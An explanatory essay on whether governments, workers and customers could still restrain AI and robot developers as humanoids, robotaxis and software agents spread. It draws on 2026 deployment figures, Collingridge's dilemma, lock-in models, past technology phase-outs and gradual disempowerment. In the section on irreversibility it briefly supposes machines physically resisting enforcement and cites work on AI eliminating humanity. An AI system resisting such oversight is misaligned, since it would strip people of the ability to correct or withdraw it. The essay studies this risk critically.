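# Whether Society Could Still Restrain Powerful AI Developers Once AI Is Widely Embodied and Autonomous

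## What it means to restrain an AI developer, and how far robots have spread

An AI developer is a company that builds an artificial intelligence system and keeps updating it. At present, regulators can refuse such a company permission to operate, courts can award damages against it, workers can strike and customers can leave. People who study AI governance, the laws and institutions that steer the technology, ask whether those pressures would still work if robots, driverless vehicles and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) did much of the work that people do now. AI developers might then be very hard to restrain, or they might be no harder to restrain than railways, carmakers and drug companies have been.

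That is a conditional question, and several of the words in it need pinning down before anyone can argue about the answer.

### Restraint, formal authority and leverage

Restraining a developer means making it do one of four things against its wishes: stop, change, withdraw or pay. A city that forbids further tests on its roads stops the developer. A regulator that orders a lower top speed makes it change its product. Withdrawal means taking machines out of use or a model off the market. Payment covers fines and damages owed to people a machine has hurt.

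An outcome counts as restraint only if it goes against the developer's own wishes. If a robot maker's engineers find a weak battery and the company chooses to pull the model, nobody has restrained it. If it pulls the model because a regulator was about to order it to, the regulator has restrained it, even without issuing the order. The two cases can look identical from outside. Payment fits the list slightly less well, because the developer may simply continue the conduct. A developer that earns a billion dollars a year from a dangerous feature and pays fifty million a year in fines is in effect paying for permission to keep it.

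Formal authority is the legal right to give a company an order. Leverage is the ability to make refusing the order cost the company more than obeying it. A body can have the first without the second. Take an imaginary small country whose buyers bring a foreign robot maker two million dollars a year. Its parliament passes a law requiring new safety software, which would cost fifty million dollars to write. The company has no office, staff or bank account there. The country has complete formal authority over robots sold on its territory, and the worst it can do to the company is end two million dollars of sales. The company will probably leave the market and never write the software. (Leverage without authority exists too: the only supplier of a vital part has no legal right to command its customer, and may still get its way.)

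Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, is a less clear case. American rules generally require a brake pedal. A manufacturer needs an exemption to put cars without one on the road, and the exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla did not apply for the exemption, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026), but the cars carry passengers in Austin, Texas. So far, the federal road safety agency's authority has not been enough to make Tesla apply. The agency may still have leverage over the company, and how much will become clear when it orders something expensive and Tesla has to choose whether to comply.

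### Developer, operator and owner

The developer is often only one of the parties behind a machine, alongside the operator who runs it and the owner who bought it. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes how this works for NEO, a 30-kilogram humanoid home robot from the American company 1X. As the developer, 1X built the AI model that moves the robot's legs and hands, and it has blocked all cooking for the first owners. When NEO meets a chore it cannot do, a 1X employee in the United States puts on a virtual reality headset, looks through the robot's cameras and steers it, so 1X is also the operator during that session. The owner must schedule the session and then let the employee in by voice or phone. The owner can also steer the robot with a headset from anywhere in the world, and is then the operator as well.

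Now suppose a government worries about strangers looking into kitchens. It could order the developer to disable remote steering in every NEO. It could instead regulate operators, by licensing the people who wear the headsets or requiring a record of each session. Or it could regulate owners, for example by penalizing those who allow remote sessions while visitors are in the house. A government with no leverage over 1X could still regulate owners, since they live within reach of its police. But it would have to enforce the rule one household at a time, while the developer could change all the robots at once.

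In early December 2026, China's industry ministry said it would seek comment on a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots (Global Times, 2026). The standard would set out separate responsibilities for developers, manufacturers and operators, and require each robot to have a tamper-proof identifier.

Sometimes one company fills all the roles. Every Cybercab that Tesla builds currently goes into its own taxi fleet, and although the company hopes to deliver some to customers before the end of 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, expects the "vast majority" to stay Tesla-owned, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab gets a for sale date at last* (2026). A single order to Tesla would cover every car it owns and runs, but if Tesla ignored the order, no independent owner or operator could refuse to run them.

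### Embodiment and autonomy

Embodied AI acts through a physical machine. Embodiment comes in degrees, from software with no body, to a machine bolted to the floor, to one that walks or drives among people. Autonomy is how long and how widely a system acts without a person approving each step. Embodiment and autonomy vary independently, and much confusion about robots comes from treating them as the same thing.

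| System | Embodiment | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Strong body, fixed in one place | Works a whole shift without approval, but usually repeats a set routine |
| Driverless taxi | A car moving among the public | Completes trip after trip with no driver, within one kind of task and a limited area |
| Software agent | None; it acts through files, accounts and networks | Can work for long stretches on many kinds of computer task |
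| General-purpose humanoid | A mobile body made for human rooms and tools | Wide by design, narrow in most of the units in use today |

General-purpose humanoids are an attempt to combine the physical strength of a factory arm, which has almost no discretion, with the discretion of a software agent, which has no body. That combination is why they figure so heavily in worries about lost control.

A machine's place on the autonomy scale depends on how people actually use it, not on how it is advertised. SMARTmania reports that in one of the first press trials, the NEO robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, needed two minutes to fold one piece of clothing and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person with a headset steered it the whole time, so it had almost no autonomy despite having a complete body. New software could give the same body more autonomy,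 so a regulator who has approved the hardware has not necessarily approved what the robot will be doing a year later.

### Deployment in December 2026

Industrial robots are already common. More than 4.6 million were in operation in 2024, according to Finance.ua's *У світі за рік продали лише 7000 людиноподібних роботів* (2026), and factories installed about 542,000 that year. Most do narrow, repetitive work. Driverless taxis are more autonomous, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, is in the lead. Tesla's plans exceed its results so far. Its head of self-driving sees "a clear path" to a fleet of millions but gave no dates, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). He also said that the main obstacles are still technical but could become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027.

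Humanoids are much scarcer. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's statistical body, counts a robot as humanoid if it looks human-like and operates autonomously in surroundings designed for people, even if it has no legs. By that definition, companies sold around 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional service use in 2025, excluding consumer and military machines, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026).

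Output has jumped since then, mostly in China. In October, an industry ministry official said the country had produced more than 40,000 humanoids by the end of June and expected to pass 100,000 for the year (高, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). Global Times gives the 40,000 as output for the first half of 2026, and the head of a national industry group claimed the same number of shipments for those six months.

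Other counts are much lower. The market research firm IDC counted just under 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the half-year, 95% of them from Chinese makers (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted a little over 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026), and Frost & Sullivan put sales at 36,000 (世界新聞網, *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%*, 2026).

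Different definitions may explain part of the gap. 廖 (2026) pointed out in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the industry group did not disclose how it counted shipments. The ministry's number could also be a running total. An earlier report put Chinese shipments for 2025 at about 14,400, and IDC's figures imply about 23,700 for the first half of 2026, which makes about 38,000 in all. That is only a guess, and the industry group's claim counts against it. Even one company's total depends on what is counted. Unitree, one of the largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215.

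#### Units produced and units at work

A robot that has left the factory may not be doing a job that people were once paid to do. IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of humanoids in 2025 went into performances, education, data collection and guided tours. According to IDC figures reported in 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to research and education, performances, and government data-collection centres, where robots practise movements so that developers can train better models. The other 31%, fewer than 8,000 machines worldwide, went to factories, shops, warehouses and tourism. The secretary general of the robotics federation told Reuters that carmakers, among the keenest early customers, were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per plant.

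Some evidence suggests that practical use is more common. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a total of only about 19,100 robots and puts over 70% of them in industrial and commercial uses. That is hard to reconcile with IDC's figures, unless "commercial" includes some of the shows and exhibitions that IDC lists separately. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) describes groups of humanoids working on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. IDC's figures also show a rising share going to practical work. Beijing's goal for this year is more modest than its production figures suggest. The government's 2026 action plan aims for tens of thousands of units in use, according to MGR Online's *จีนเปิดแผนปฏิบัติการปี 26 หนุนใช้งานหุ่นยนต์ฮิวมานอยด์*.

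#### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla is the clearest example of the gap between building robots and having useful ones. In October 2026 it told shareholders that production of its humanoid, Optimus, had begun on high-volume lines in Fremont, California, where it used to assemble two car models. It gave no unit count or price, and the first robots go to an internal programme, the "Optimus Academy", to collect training data, as Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026) reported. A month earlier, Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026) relayed a report from the news site The Information that Tesla was already making several hundred a week in August, up from a few dozen in the spring. Most were used for testing and data collection. The few at work in Tesla's factories stayed in supervised areas and did tasks that engineers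 had specifically programmed.

Musk now expects to deliver the first robots to outside companies at the end of 2027, after several earlier postponements. The reasons are fairly basic:

- **Hands.** The fingers have to be gentle enough for fragile objects and tough enough for millions of repeated movements, and the hands remain among the hardest parts to get right.
- **Durability.** Musk said that it would make no sense to sell a robot that breaks down after a few weeks, as Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase* (2026) recounts.
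- **Generalisation**, the ability to handle a task or setting outside the training. Without it each new job needs its own engineering, and the robot is closer to a factory arm with legs.

Production targets should be kept separate from these figures. Tesla wants to reach 20,000 robots a week, about a million a year, which Musk says will take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2026). At that rate, Tesla would take less than nine days to match IDC's worldwide count for the first half of 2026. 1X (2026) announced a factory able to build 10,000 NEOs a year and a plan for more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. It also said that buyers had ordered the whole first year's capacity in five days, but orders don't show how many robots are in use.

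Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments in 2030 range from IDC's 750,000 to Bank of America's 1.2 million. They may be too low, since IDC raised its own forecast by about half within months. Even 1.2 million would be only about a quarter of the number of industrial robots already in use in 2024, though a humanoid that worked as advertised could do far more kinds of jobs than a robot arm.

So AI is not yet widely embodied and autonomous, as the question supposes. Societies do not depend on humanoids for anything important in December 2026, and a government that banned them all tomorrow would mostly affect researchers, teachers and trade-fair audiences. The present is therefore a poor test of restraint under wide deployment, but a convenient time to prepare for it. The remaining questions are which sources of restraint would survive if the machines did spread through the economy, and whether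 the loss of any others would be irreversible in practice.

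## Why control may become harder to regain over time

A ban on humanoid robots would cause almost no disruption in 2026 but might cause a great deal in 2036, although by then people would know much more about what the robots do wrong. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The fear that delay will put AI developers beyond restraint derives from his argument.

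### Collingridge's dilemma

According to Collingridge, people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it does or will do harm and are able to change it. Early in a technology's life, they can change it easily but don't have enough evidence of harm to justify doing so. Later the evidence is plentiful, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

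Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it had no way to foresee smog or the harm from lead in petrol. By the time he wrote, those effects were obvious, but suburbs, oil companies and millions of jobs had grown up around the car.

A technology becomes entrenched as other technologies adjust to it, because changing it then means changing many things at once. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes Collingridge's description of a mature technology as "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that controlling it is extremely difficult.

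Collingridge also described other obstacles that later writers tend to leave out, according to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Competing firms or countries race to perfect one design and stop looking at alternatives. Experts with a stake in the technology shield it from criticism. Mistakes in large installations that take years to build are also slow and expensive to correct.

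Collingridge's wording leaves some room for disagreement. He wrote that late control is "costly and slow", but also that controlling a technology is "not rarely impossible". A society that can restrain a robot maker only at great expense is in a very different position from one that can't do it at all.

### The argument applied to AI

Applied to AI developers, the argument goes roughly like this:

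1. Deployment creates dependence. Businesses, households and governments arrange their work around the machines.
2. Dependence raises the cost of withdrawing the machines.
3. The developer's power grows with deployment.
4. Public institutions act more slowly than deployment proceeds.
5. Therefore, the longer a society delays, the less able it is to restrain the developer.

The conclusion follows only if nothing on society's side grows fast enough to compensate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express this as a gap: G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI is the relevant capability of AI systems, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, limit and interrupt them. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap widens. But neither quantity has an agreed unit, and a widening gap may still be safe if the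 safeguards had a margin to spare. So the numbered argument can at best show whether the gap is widening, not how much restraint would be left in 2036.

#### How adoption feeds on itself

The economist W. Brian Arthur described how deployment can create dependence. Many technologies have increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each new user makes them more valuable to the next. Engineers learn from machines in use and improve them. Networks can have the same effect. *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains more from a track gauge if more of the connecting railways use it. Robots could easily fit this pattern, because every working robot can produce data for training the model that all the others run.

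Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled a market in which buyers with different tastes arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. In a version with made-up numbers, half of all warehouse owners get 10 units of value from robot A and 8 from robot B, and the other half get the reverse. Each sale of a robot adds 0.5 units to its value for later buyers.

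At first, everyone buys their favourite, and the lead of one robot over the other changes at random, like the lead of heads over tails in repeated coin tosses. But once A is five sales ahead, its lead is worth 2.5 units, more than the 2 units by which B's natural customers prefer B, so they and everyone after them buy A. On average, one of the two robots takes over the market after only 25 sales. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes the general result, in which every newcomer eventually picks the same technology whatever their own preference, even if it is not the better one.

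Suppose a regulator learns that A's off switch is unreliable and offers a subsidy to anyone who buys B. When A is five sales ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.5 wins back B's natural customers. If the regulator waits until A has made another hundred sales, it needs a subsidy of more than 50.5 to win back the same customers, even though it has become no weaker in the meantime.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, describes the result as hard to change with ordinary taxes or subsidies. An order that binds everyone at once may still work where small incentives fail. Arthur's 1983 paper gives the example of an island where drivers are free to choose a side of the road. Once nearly everyone drives on the left, paying a few drivers to try the right would be useless, but a government can order everybody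 to switch on the same day. Sweden did this in 1967, after about four years of preparation.

Not every technology has increasing returns. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. If robot makers similarly ran short of motors or materials as they expanded, several companies would probably share the market, and customers could switch between them more easily.

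#### Lost skills and the cost of withdrawal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how dependence on AI could reinforce itself. In its scenario, companies that decline to use AI fall behind competitors that use it. AI systems begin with emails and administrative tasks, then run projects and departments, and eventually manage supply chains too complicated for any person to follow. At that point only more AI can keep up with the AI already in place. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and halting the systems would cut off their livelihoods. They give up control through a long series of sensible decisions to save time or money, without anyone deciding to give it up.

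If a port replaced its crane drivers with an automated system, it could probably rehire most of them a year later. After fifteen years, the port authority would still have the same legal right to turn the system off, but many of the drivers would have retired, the local training school would have closed, and the new cranes would have no driver's cabs.

Hendrycks and his co-authors assert this loss of skills but don't measure it. It seems likely for jobs that people learn over years from other workers, and less likely for jobs that a newcomer can pick up in a week. How much harder it makes withdrawal also depends on preparation. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access to a system and still find it very hard to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. They add that fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions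 can make intervention easier. For example, the port could keep a few cranes with cabs and pay some people to drive them.

A society can depend on a technology and still give orders to the companies that supply it, so dependence on AI would not necessarily end society's ability to restrain AI developers. *Superintelligence Strategy* aptly compares future AI to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. Rich societies depend on electricity for almost everything, but in many of them a regulator still approves the prices that grid companies charge and fines them for failures.

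#### The developer's growing power

The argument therefore needs its separate premise about the developer, which increasing returns again partly support. A company that gets ahead, by luck or clever strategy, may gain further advantages and dominate the market. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page gives the example of Facebook and Myspace. Arthur's formal model doesn't cover this, because it assumes that nobody owns the competing technologies or sets their prices, and AI developers do both.

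The historian Thomas Hughes described the political side as technological momentum. A young technical system is fairly open to outside influence. As it grows, it acquires factories, specialised engineers, investors and officials whose careers depend on it, and it becomes harder to redirect. One of his cases was high-pressure hydrogenation, which German chemists used to make ammonia, then methanol, and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s IG Farben, the company that owned the process, had put so much money and expertise into synthetic petrol that it needed a guaranteed buyer, and in 1933 it made an agreement with the Nazi government. Hughes thought a war, a depression or an oil crisis could still change the course of a system with momentum.

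A robot developer with a million machines in use would have suppliers, customers and shareholders, many of whom would lose money if the machines were withdrawn and would object loudly.

But deployment also gives a government more to threaten. The imaginary small country that wanted new safety software had only two million dollars of yearly sales to threaten. If its buyers spent two billion, the company would almost certainly write the software. By then the company might also have a local office, a repair network and a bank account that a court could freeze. As deployment widens, the developer would lose more by refusing and the country would lose more from a withdrawal, and it isn't obvious which loss grows faster. I couldn't make an informed guess without knowing how many other suppliers the country has.

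#### The pace of deployment and of rule-making

Robot deployment may grow faster than institutions can respond. Suppose a ministry takes 18 months to draft a binding standard for humanoids, of the kind China has now proposed. If yearly output grows sixfold each year, it will be about 14.7 times higher (6^1.5) by the time the draft is finished. If it only doubles each year, it will be about 2.8 times higher (2^1.5).

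| Starting from 10,000 robots a year | Sixfold growth each year | Doubling each year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate of output after 9 months | about 38,000 | about 17,000 |
| Yearly rate of output after 18 months | about 147,000 | about 28,000 |
| Robots built during the 18 months | about 76,000 | about 26,000 |

The sixfold rate is an illustration, slightly above the recent growth in IDC's count of humanoid shipments, which started from a tiny base. Doubling each year is closer to IDC's forecast for 2030, which implies growth of just under 100% a year if shipments reach 50,000 this year.

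The last row matters most for restraint, because those robots are already in homes and warehouses before the standard applies to anyone, and a rule for new models would miss them. The speed of drafting also matters more when the market is growing fast. If the ministry finished in 9 months instead of 18, the market would be about a quarter of the size it would reach by 18 months under sixfold growth, and about three-fifths of the size under doubling.

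Still, slow drafting does not necessarily weaken control. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, existing restrictions may cover the new machines, and a government may delay deployment until further controls are ready. If no robot may operate without a permit, 18 months of drafting mostly hurts the developer. Slow drafting is most likely to weaken control where companies may deploy first and regulators have to catch up.

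### Costly, slow and irreversible

A loss of control is irreversible only if no realistic means of restoring it remain. Sienicki and Sienicki apply this test to permanent human disempowerment, and they add that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove irreversibility. Arguments about lost control often treat a loss that would be extremely hard to undo as one that can never be undone. Anyone who claims a loss is irreversible has to explain why no realistic means of recovery remain.

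Suppose all of a city's buses drive themselves. The mayor could suspend them tomorrow, which would be quick but disruptive, because 200,000 people would be unable to get to work. Replacing the software with 3,000 human drivers would be affordable but slow, perhaps taking three years of recruiting and training. The loss of control would be irreversible only if there were no one to train as drivers, no other supplier and no authority that the operator would obey, with no realistic prospect of getting any of them back.

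Regaining control might be effectively impossible if no government would ever accept the disruption involved, but governments do accept severe disruption when they are frightened enough. In 2020 many of them closed large parts of their economies for weeks, which few people would have thought politically possible a year earlier.

By this test, the passage on "irreversible entanglement" in *Superintelligence Strategy* mostly supports a weaker claim than its title. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI becoming more and more disruptive to shut off. Control would be lost irreversibly only if something also ruled out the disruptive ways of regaining it. That could happen if people couldn't relearn the necessary skills in time, if machines could physically resist enforcement, or through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because institutions no longer need their work or consent.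 Each of these needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that shutdown is becoming more disruptive.

### Three technologies that governments withdrew

Governments have phased out technologies that people had used for decades, including leaded petrol, CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, the ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans) and nuclear power in Germany. These cases suggest that entrenchment does not always put a technology beyond control.

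| Withdrawal | First agreed limits to final exit | Substitute | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol for American cars | 1973 to 1996 | Unleaded petrol, made with other additives and refining methods | Makers of lead additives, above all the Ethyl Corporation |
| CFCs under the Montreal Protocol | 1987 to 2010 | Other refrigerants and propellants, some still in development in 1987 | Chemical companies, including DuPont until 1986 |
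| Nuclear power in Germany | 2000 to 2023 | Coal, gas, wind, solar and imported electricity | The electricity companies and their political allies |

All three took roughly two decades. Each comes to 23 years, but that exact match is a coincidence and depends on the dates chosen.

Lead had been in American petrol since 1923, and for much of that time scientific opinion relied heavily on Robert Kehoe, a researcher whom the lead industry funded. According to Genus and Stirling, his findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure, and Collingridge used the term "Kehoe problem" for fields that a few experts dominate. When the Environmental Protection Agency finally limited lead, the Ethyl Corporation sued and lost. Carmakers, a powerful group, also needed filling stations to sell unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they were fitting from the 1975 models onward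 to meet pollution rules. The rest of the world took far longer to stop using lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Governments began restricting CFCs before substitutes were available for every use. Chemists identified the threat to the ozone layer in 1974, and the treaty of 1987 at first required rich countries only to cut their use by about half. Later amendments required a full phase-out as the evidence grew stronger and more substitutes became available. Rich countries had almost finished by 1996, and poorer ones had until 2010. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed regulation for years before supporting international limits in 1986. Although governments regained control of the companies, the damage has outlasted the production of CFCs, and scientists expect the ozone hole over Antarctica to close only around the 2060s.

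The German case was messier. The government and the electricity companies agreed on a phase-out in 2000. A new government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, and then reversed itself within months, after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. It shut eight of the 17 reactors almost at once, in a country that had been getting more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power. The last three closed in April 2023. The companies won about 2.4 billion euros in compensation. Collingridge had regarded nuclear power as the technology that showed his dilemma most strongly, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. A rich industrial country nevertheless gave it up completely. (Whether that was wise is a separate question.)

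These cases are good evidence that an entrenched technology can still be withdrawn. They are weaker evidence that a society could withdraw its robots. I picked withdrawals that succeeded, and nobody has withdrawn the car. The things that governments removed were also fairly narrow. Lead was an additive, and drivers kept their cars when it was removed. German households kept their electricity and mostly couldn't tell where it came from. None of the three technologies was doubling in size every year during the legal disputes.

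If a city bans one developer's robotaxis over a fault, a rival's cars may be able to take over the trips, much as unleaded petrol replaced leaded. If every developer's cars share the fault, or there is only one developer, the substitute is human drivers. The city would then need enough people who can still drive for a living, and their number tends to fall as the city comes to depend on robotaxis.

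### Where control has improved with time

The opposing view, argued at length in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that societies usually get better at controlling a technology as it ages, because they learn how it fails and build institutions to deal with it. Collingridge drew mainly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s, and the following decades went better than a strict reading of his dilemma would predict. Industrial democracies cut many kinds of pollution while their economies grew. Regulators typically lose their first dispute or two with a well-connected industry, but the harm becomes easier to prove as it grows, and remedies become harder to dismiss as impossible once engineers start developing them. The article concedes that "we put millions of dirty cars on the road first" and clean them up afterwards.

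Car safety followed a similar course. Congress first gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars in 1966, when cars were already deeply entrenched and Americans had more than 90 million vehicles. About 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles driven that year, compared with fewer than 1.5 in recent years. Better roads and better emergency medicine explain some of the decline, but the government still gained power over carmakers decades after it was supposedly too late.

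Aviation has done even better, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* offers an explanation that also applies to nuclear plants. Nobody can predict every way such complicated systems might fail, but designers can build in several layers of protection. A limited number of competent organisations run standardised equipment, and lessons from one failure spread to all of them. The possible disasters are also so vivid that hardly anyone opposes strict control in principle.

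Some of this would probably carry over to robots. Existing product safety rules can probably adapt to familiar harms, such as a humanoid crushing someone's hand. A fleet that runs on one developer's software also has some of aviation's advantages, since a single correction could reach every machine. The comparison fits general-purpose AI less well. The article finds control hardest where the harm depends on how people choose to use a technology, or where one name covers a loose collection of different things, and it lists artificial intelligence as an example of the latter. It is optimistic about letting control catch up later, but only if the damage in the meantime includes no sudden collapse or irreversible loss.

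The history of cars suggests a way to reconcile the two views. Since 1908, governments have become much better at making carmakers change their products and pay for harm, but much less able to imagine life without cars. If robots follow the same path, delay would generally make it harder to stop or withdraw them, but often not harder to change them. That would be reassuring if software could fix every serious problem, but much less so if some problems could be solved only by removing the robots.

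### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge thought that prediction early in a technology's life was hopeless, so people should prefer decisions they could easily correct. In a correctable decision, "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and then undone quickly at little cost. He regarded preferring such decisions as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. He admitted that flexibility is usually expensive.

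Croy bases his objection on that admission. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring for it either, so Collingridge's advice gives no way to decide how much to spend on keeping a technology correctable. If a mistake turns out to be trivial, the money spent guarding against it was wasted. Sometimes speed matters more than correctability, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Collingridge answered that one can judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system itself, without forecasting how it will fare. Croy replies that flexibility is worth pursuing only if serious mistakes are reasonably likely, and that this is a prediction. He also doubts that people are ever completely ignorant of a technology's effects or completely too late to change them. Someone forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 knew far more than anyone had known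 about the car in 1908.

I think Croy is right that some forecasting is unavoidable, but the objection is weaker for robots than it would have been in 1908. People can already name several mistakes worth insuring against, such as a faulty update that reaches a whole fleet, or a sole supplier that refuses an order. They don't know how likely these are, so it's hard to decide how much insurance is right, but some is still justified.

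Collingridge treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs that a technology would be hard to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, he found these signs in nuclear power, the American space shuttle and big irrigation schemes, among other cases. A humanoid robot shows few of them. It is small, can be mass-produced, and works in rooms made for people. If its owner has to switch it off, a person can take over its work with the same tools. The data centres that train its software show more of the signs, because they are huge, expensive and slow to build.

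The robot's advantage could also disappear without any change to the robot. A warehouse owner who narrows the aisles until only machines fit, or removes the lighting and heating, saves money every month but loses the option of putting people back. Croy recommends that some of the alternatives under development be correctable, not that every technology be. For warehouses, that could mean keeping some of them fit for people to work in and paying more for heating.

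## Whether people keep bargaining power when machines do the work

If people can still work in an automated warehouse, its owner can hire them back. This gives workers some bargaining power, because an owner who may need them next month has a reason to listen to them now. Something similar may be true of whole societies. If governments and companies pay attention to people partly because they need them, machines that do the work could leave voters, unions and customers with less power, even if their legal rights stay the same.

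### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for this worry. It argues that people as a whole could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if each machine does exactly what its owner wants. Most stories of lost control involve an AI system seizing power or a person using one to do so, but gradual disempowerment requires neither.

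The argument starts from the claim that these institutions serve people fairly well today but are not guaranteed to continue doing so. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. People also influence institutions simply because institutions need them. For example, a state that impoverishes its citizens loses tax revenue, whether or not anyone protests. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than voting, and that people overlook it because every society so far has needed its people.

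Governments and companies need at least four things from ordinary people:

| What people supply | How they can withhold it | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Strikes, resignations, slow work | Software agents and robots |
| Spending | Boycotts, buying from a rival | Sales to other companies, governments and a few rich owners |
| Taxes | Evasion, or simply earning less | Taxes on the profits of AI companies |
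| Compliance | Protest, disobedience, refusing orders | Automated administration, surveillance and policing |

The next premise is that AI could remove these needs. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work, but AI might be able to do that work too. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, most households would also lose the income that makes them worth selling to.

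People would then lose much of their power to enforce their votes and rights. A union could still call a strike, but the employer could replace its members with machines. Elections would still take place, but a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would lose less by ignoring the results. People might even be richer than before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, where people live comfortably but have little say over where society goes.

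Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government taxed the machines' owners and paid everyone an income, it would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. People would depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them, so the state would have leverage over its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a loss of power in one area spreads to others, because economic power brings political influence, and that the result could be effectively irreversible.

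The four needs would probably not disappear together. Someone who lives on a state payment can't strike, but can still refuse to buy a home robot from a company that behaves badly. If there were a rival company, a boycott could work even in a country with no jobs. Jobless people can also block a road, so they would lose the power to withhold compliance only if machines could replace police and soldiers. AI most directly threatens the need for labour, and how much of that need remains would depend on robots.

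### What robots add to software

Software agents could replace accountants and programmers, but crane drivers would still be able to stop a port. As long as people are needed to move goods, care for patients and maintain power cables, those who do this work can cause immediate disruption by walking out. They could even strike on behalf of office workers who have lost their own bargaining power. Robots would remove this last source of bargaining power, but at the end of 2026 they are far from doing so, since few humanoids do practical work yet.

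Two imaginary ports each move 10,000 containers a day and earn $200 per container. People do all the work at one, while at the other, robots handle 90% of the cargo from ship to gate and people handle the rest. Both ports install new traffic software, which directs the drivers at the human port and steers the robots at the automated one. The dockworkers at both ports think the software is dangerous and strike to have it removed. Removing it would cost each port $20 million, and each union can pay its members for 40 days.

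A strike costs the port staffed by people $2 million a day. After ten days, it has lost $20 million, as much as agreeing to the union's demands would cost, so it has good reason to give in. The automated port loses only $200,000 a day, so it would take 100 days to lose that much, but the union runs out of money on day 40.

But "robots handle 90%" can describe very different ports. If robots do 90% of the work on every container but people still fasten each one to the ship, a strike would stop all the cargo. In another port, robots might handle 90% of the containers without help, while people handle the rest and repair the robots. If those people went on strike and 2% of the working robots broke down each day, the port could move 0.9 × 0.98^*n* of its usual cargo on day *n*, which falls to about half by day 30.

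| Port | Cargo stopped by a strike | Days until the port has lost $20 million | Could the union last that long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | All of it | 10 | Yes |
| Robots handle 90% of containers by themselves | 10% | 100 | No |
| Robots do 90% of the work, and people fasten every container | All of it | 10 | Yes |
| Robots handle 90% of containers, and strikers also repair the robots | 10% at first, about half by day 30 | 31 | Yes |

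Partial automation can leave a small group of workers with as much power as the whole workforce once had, or even more, since a strike fund lasts longer when it supports fewer people. They lose this power once machines can also do the remaining jobs, such as fastening and repairs. General-purpose robots might take over many of these jobs at once, whereas earlier machines needed new engineering for each.

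If the automated port in this example has a tenth as many workers, a given pay rise costs it a tenth as much, so the union may still win one. But removing the software costs $20 million however few people the port employs. Automation could therefore leave the remaining workers well paid but unable to change how the machines behave.

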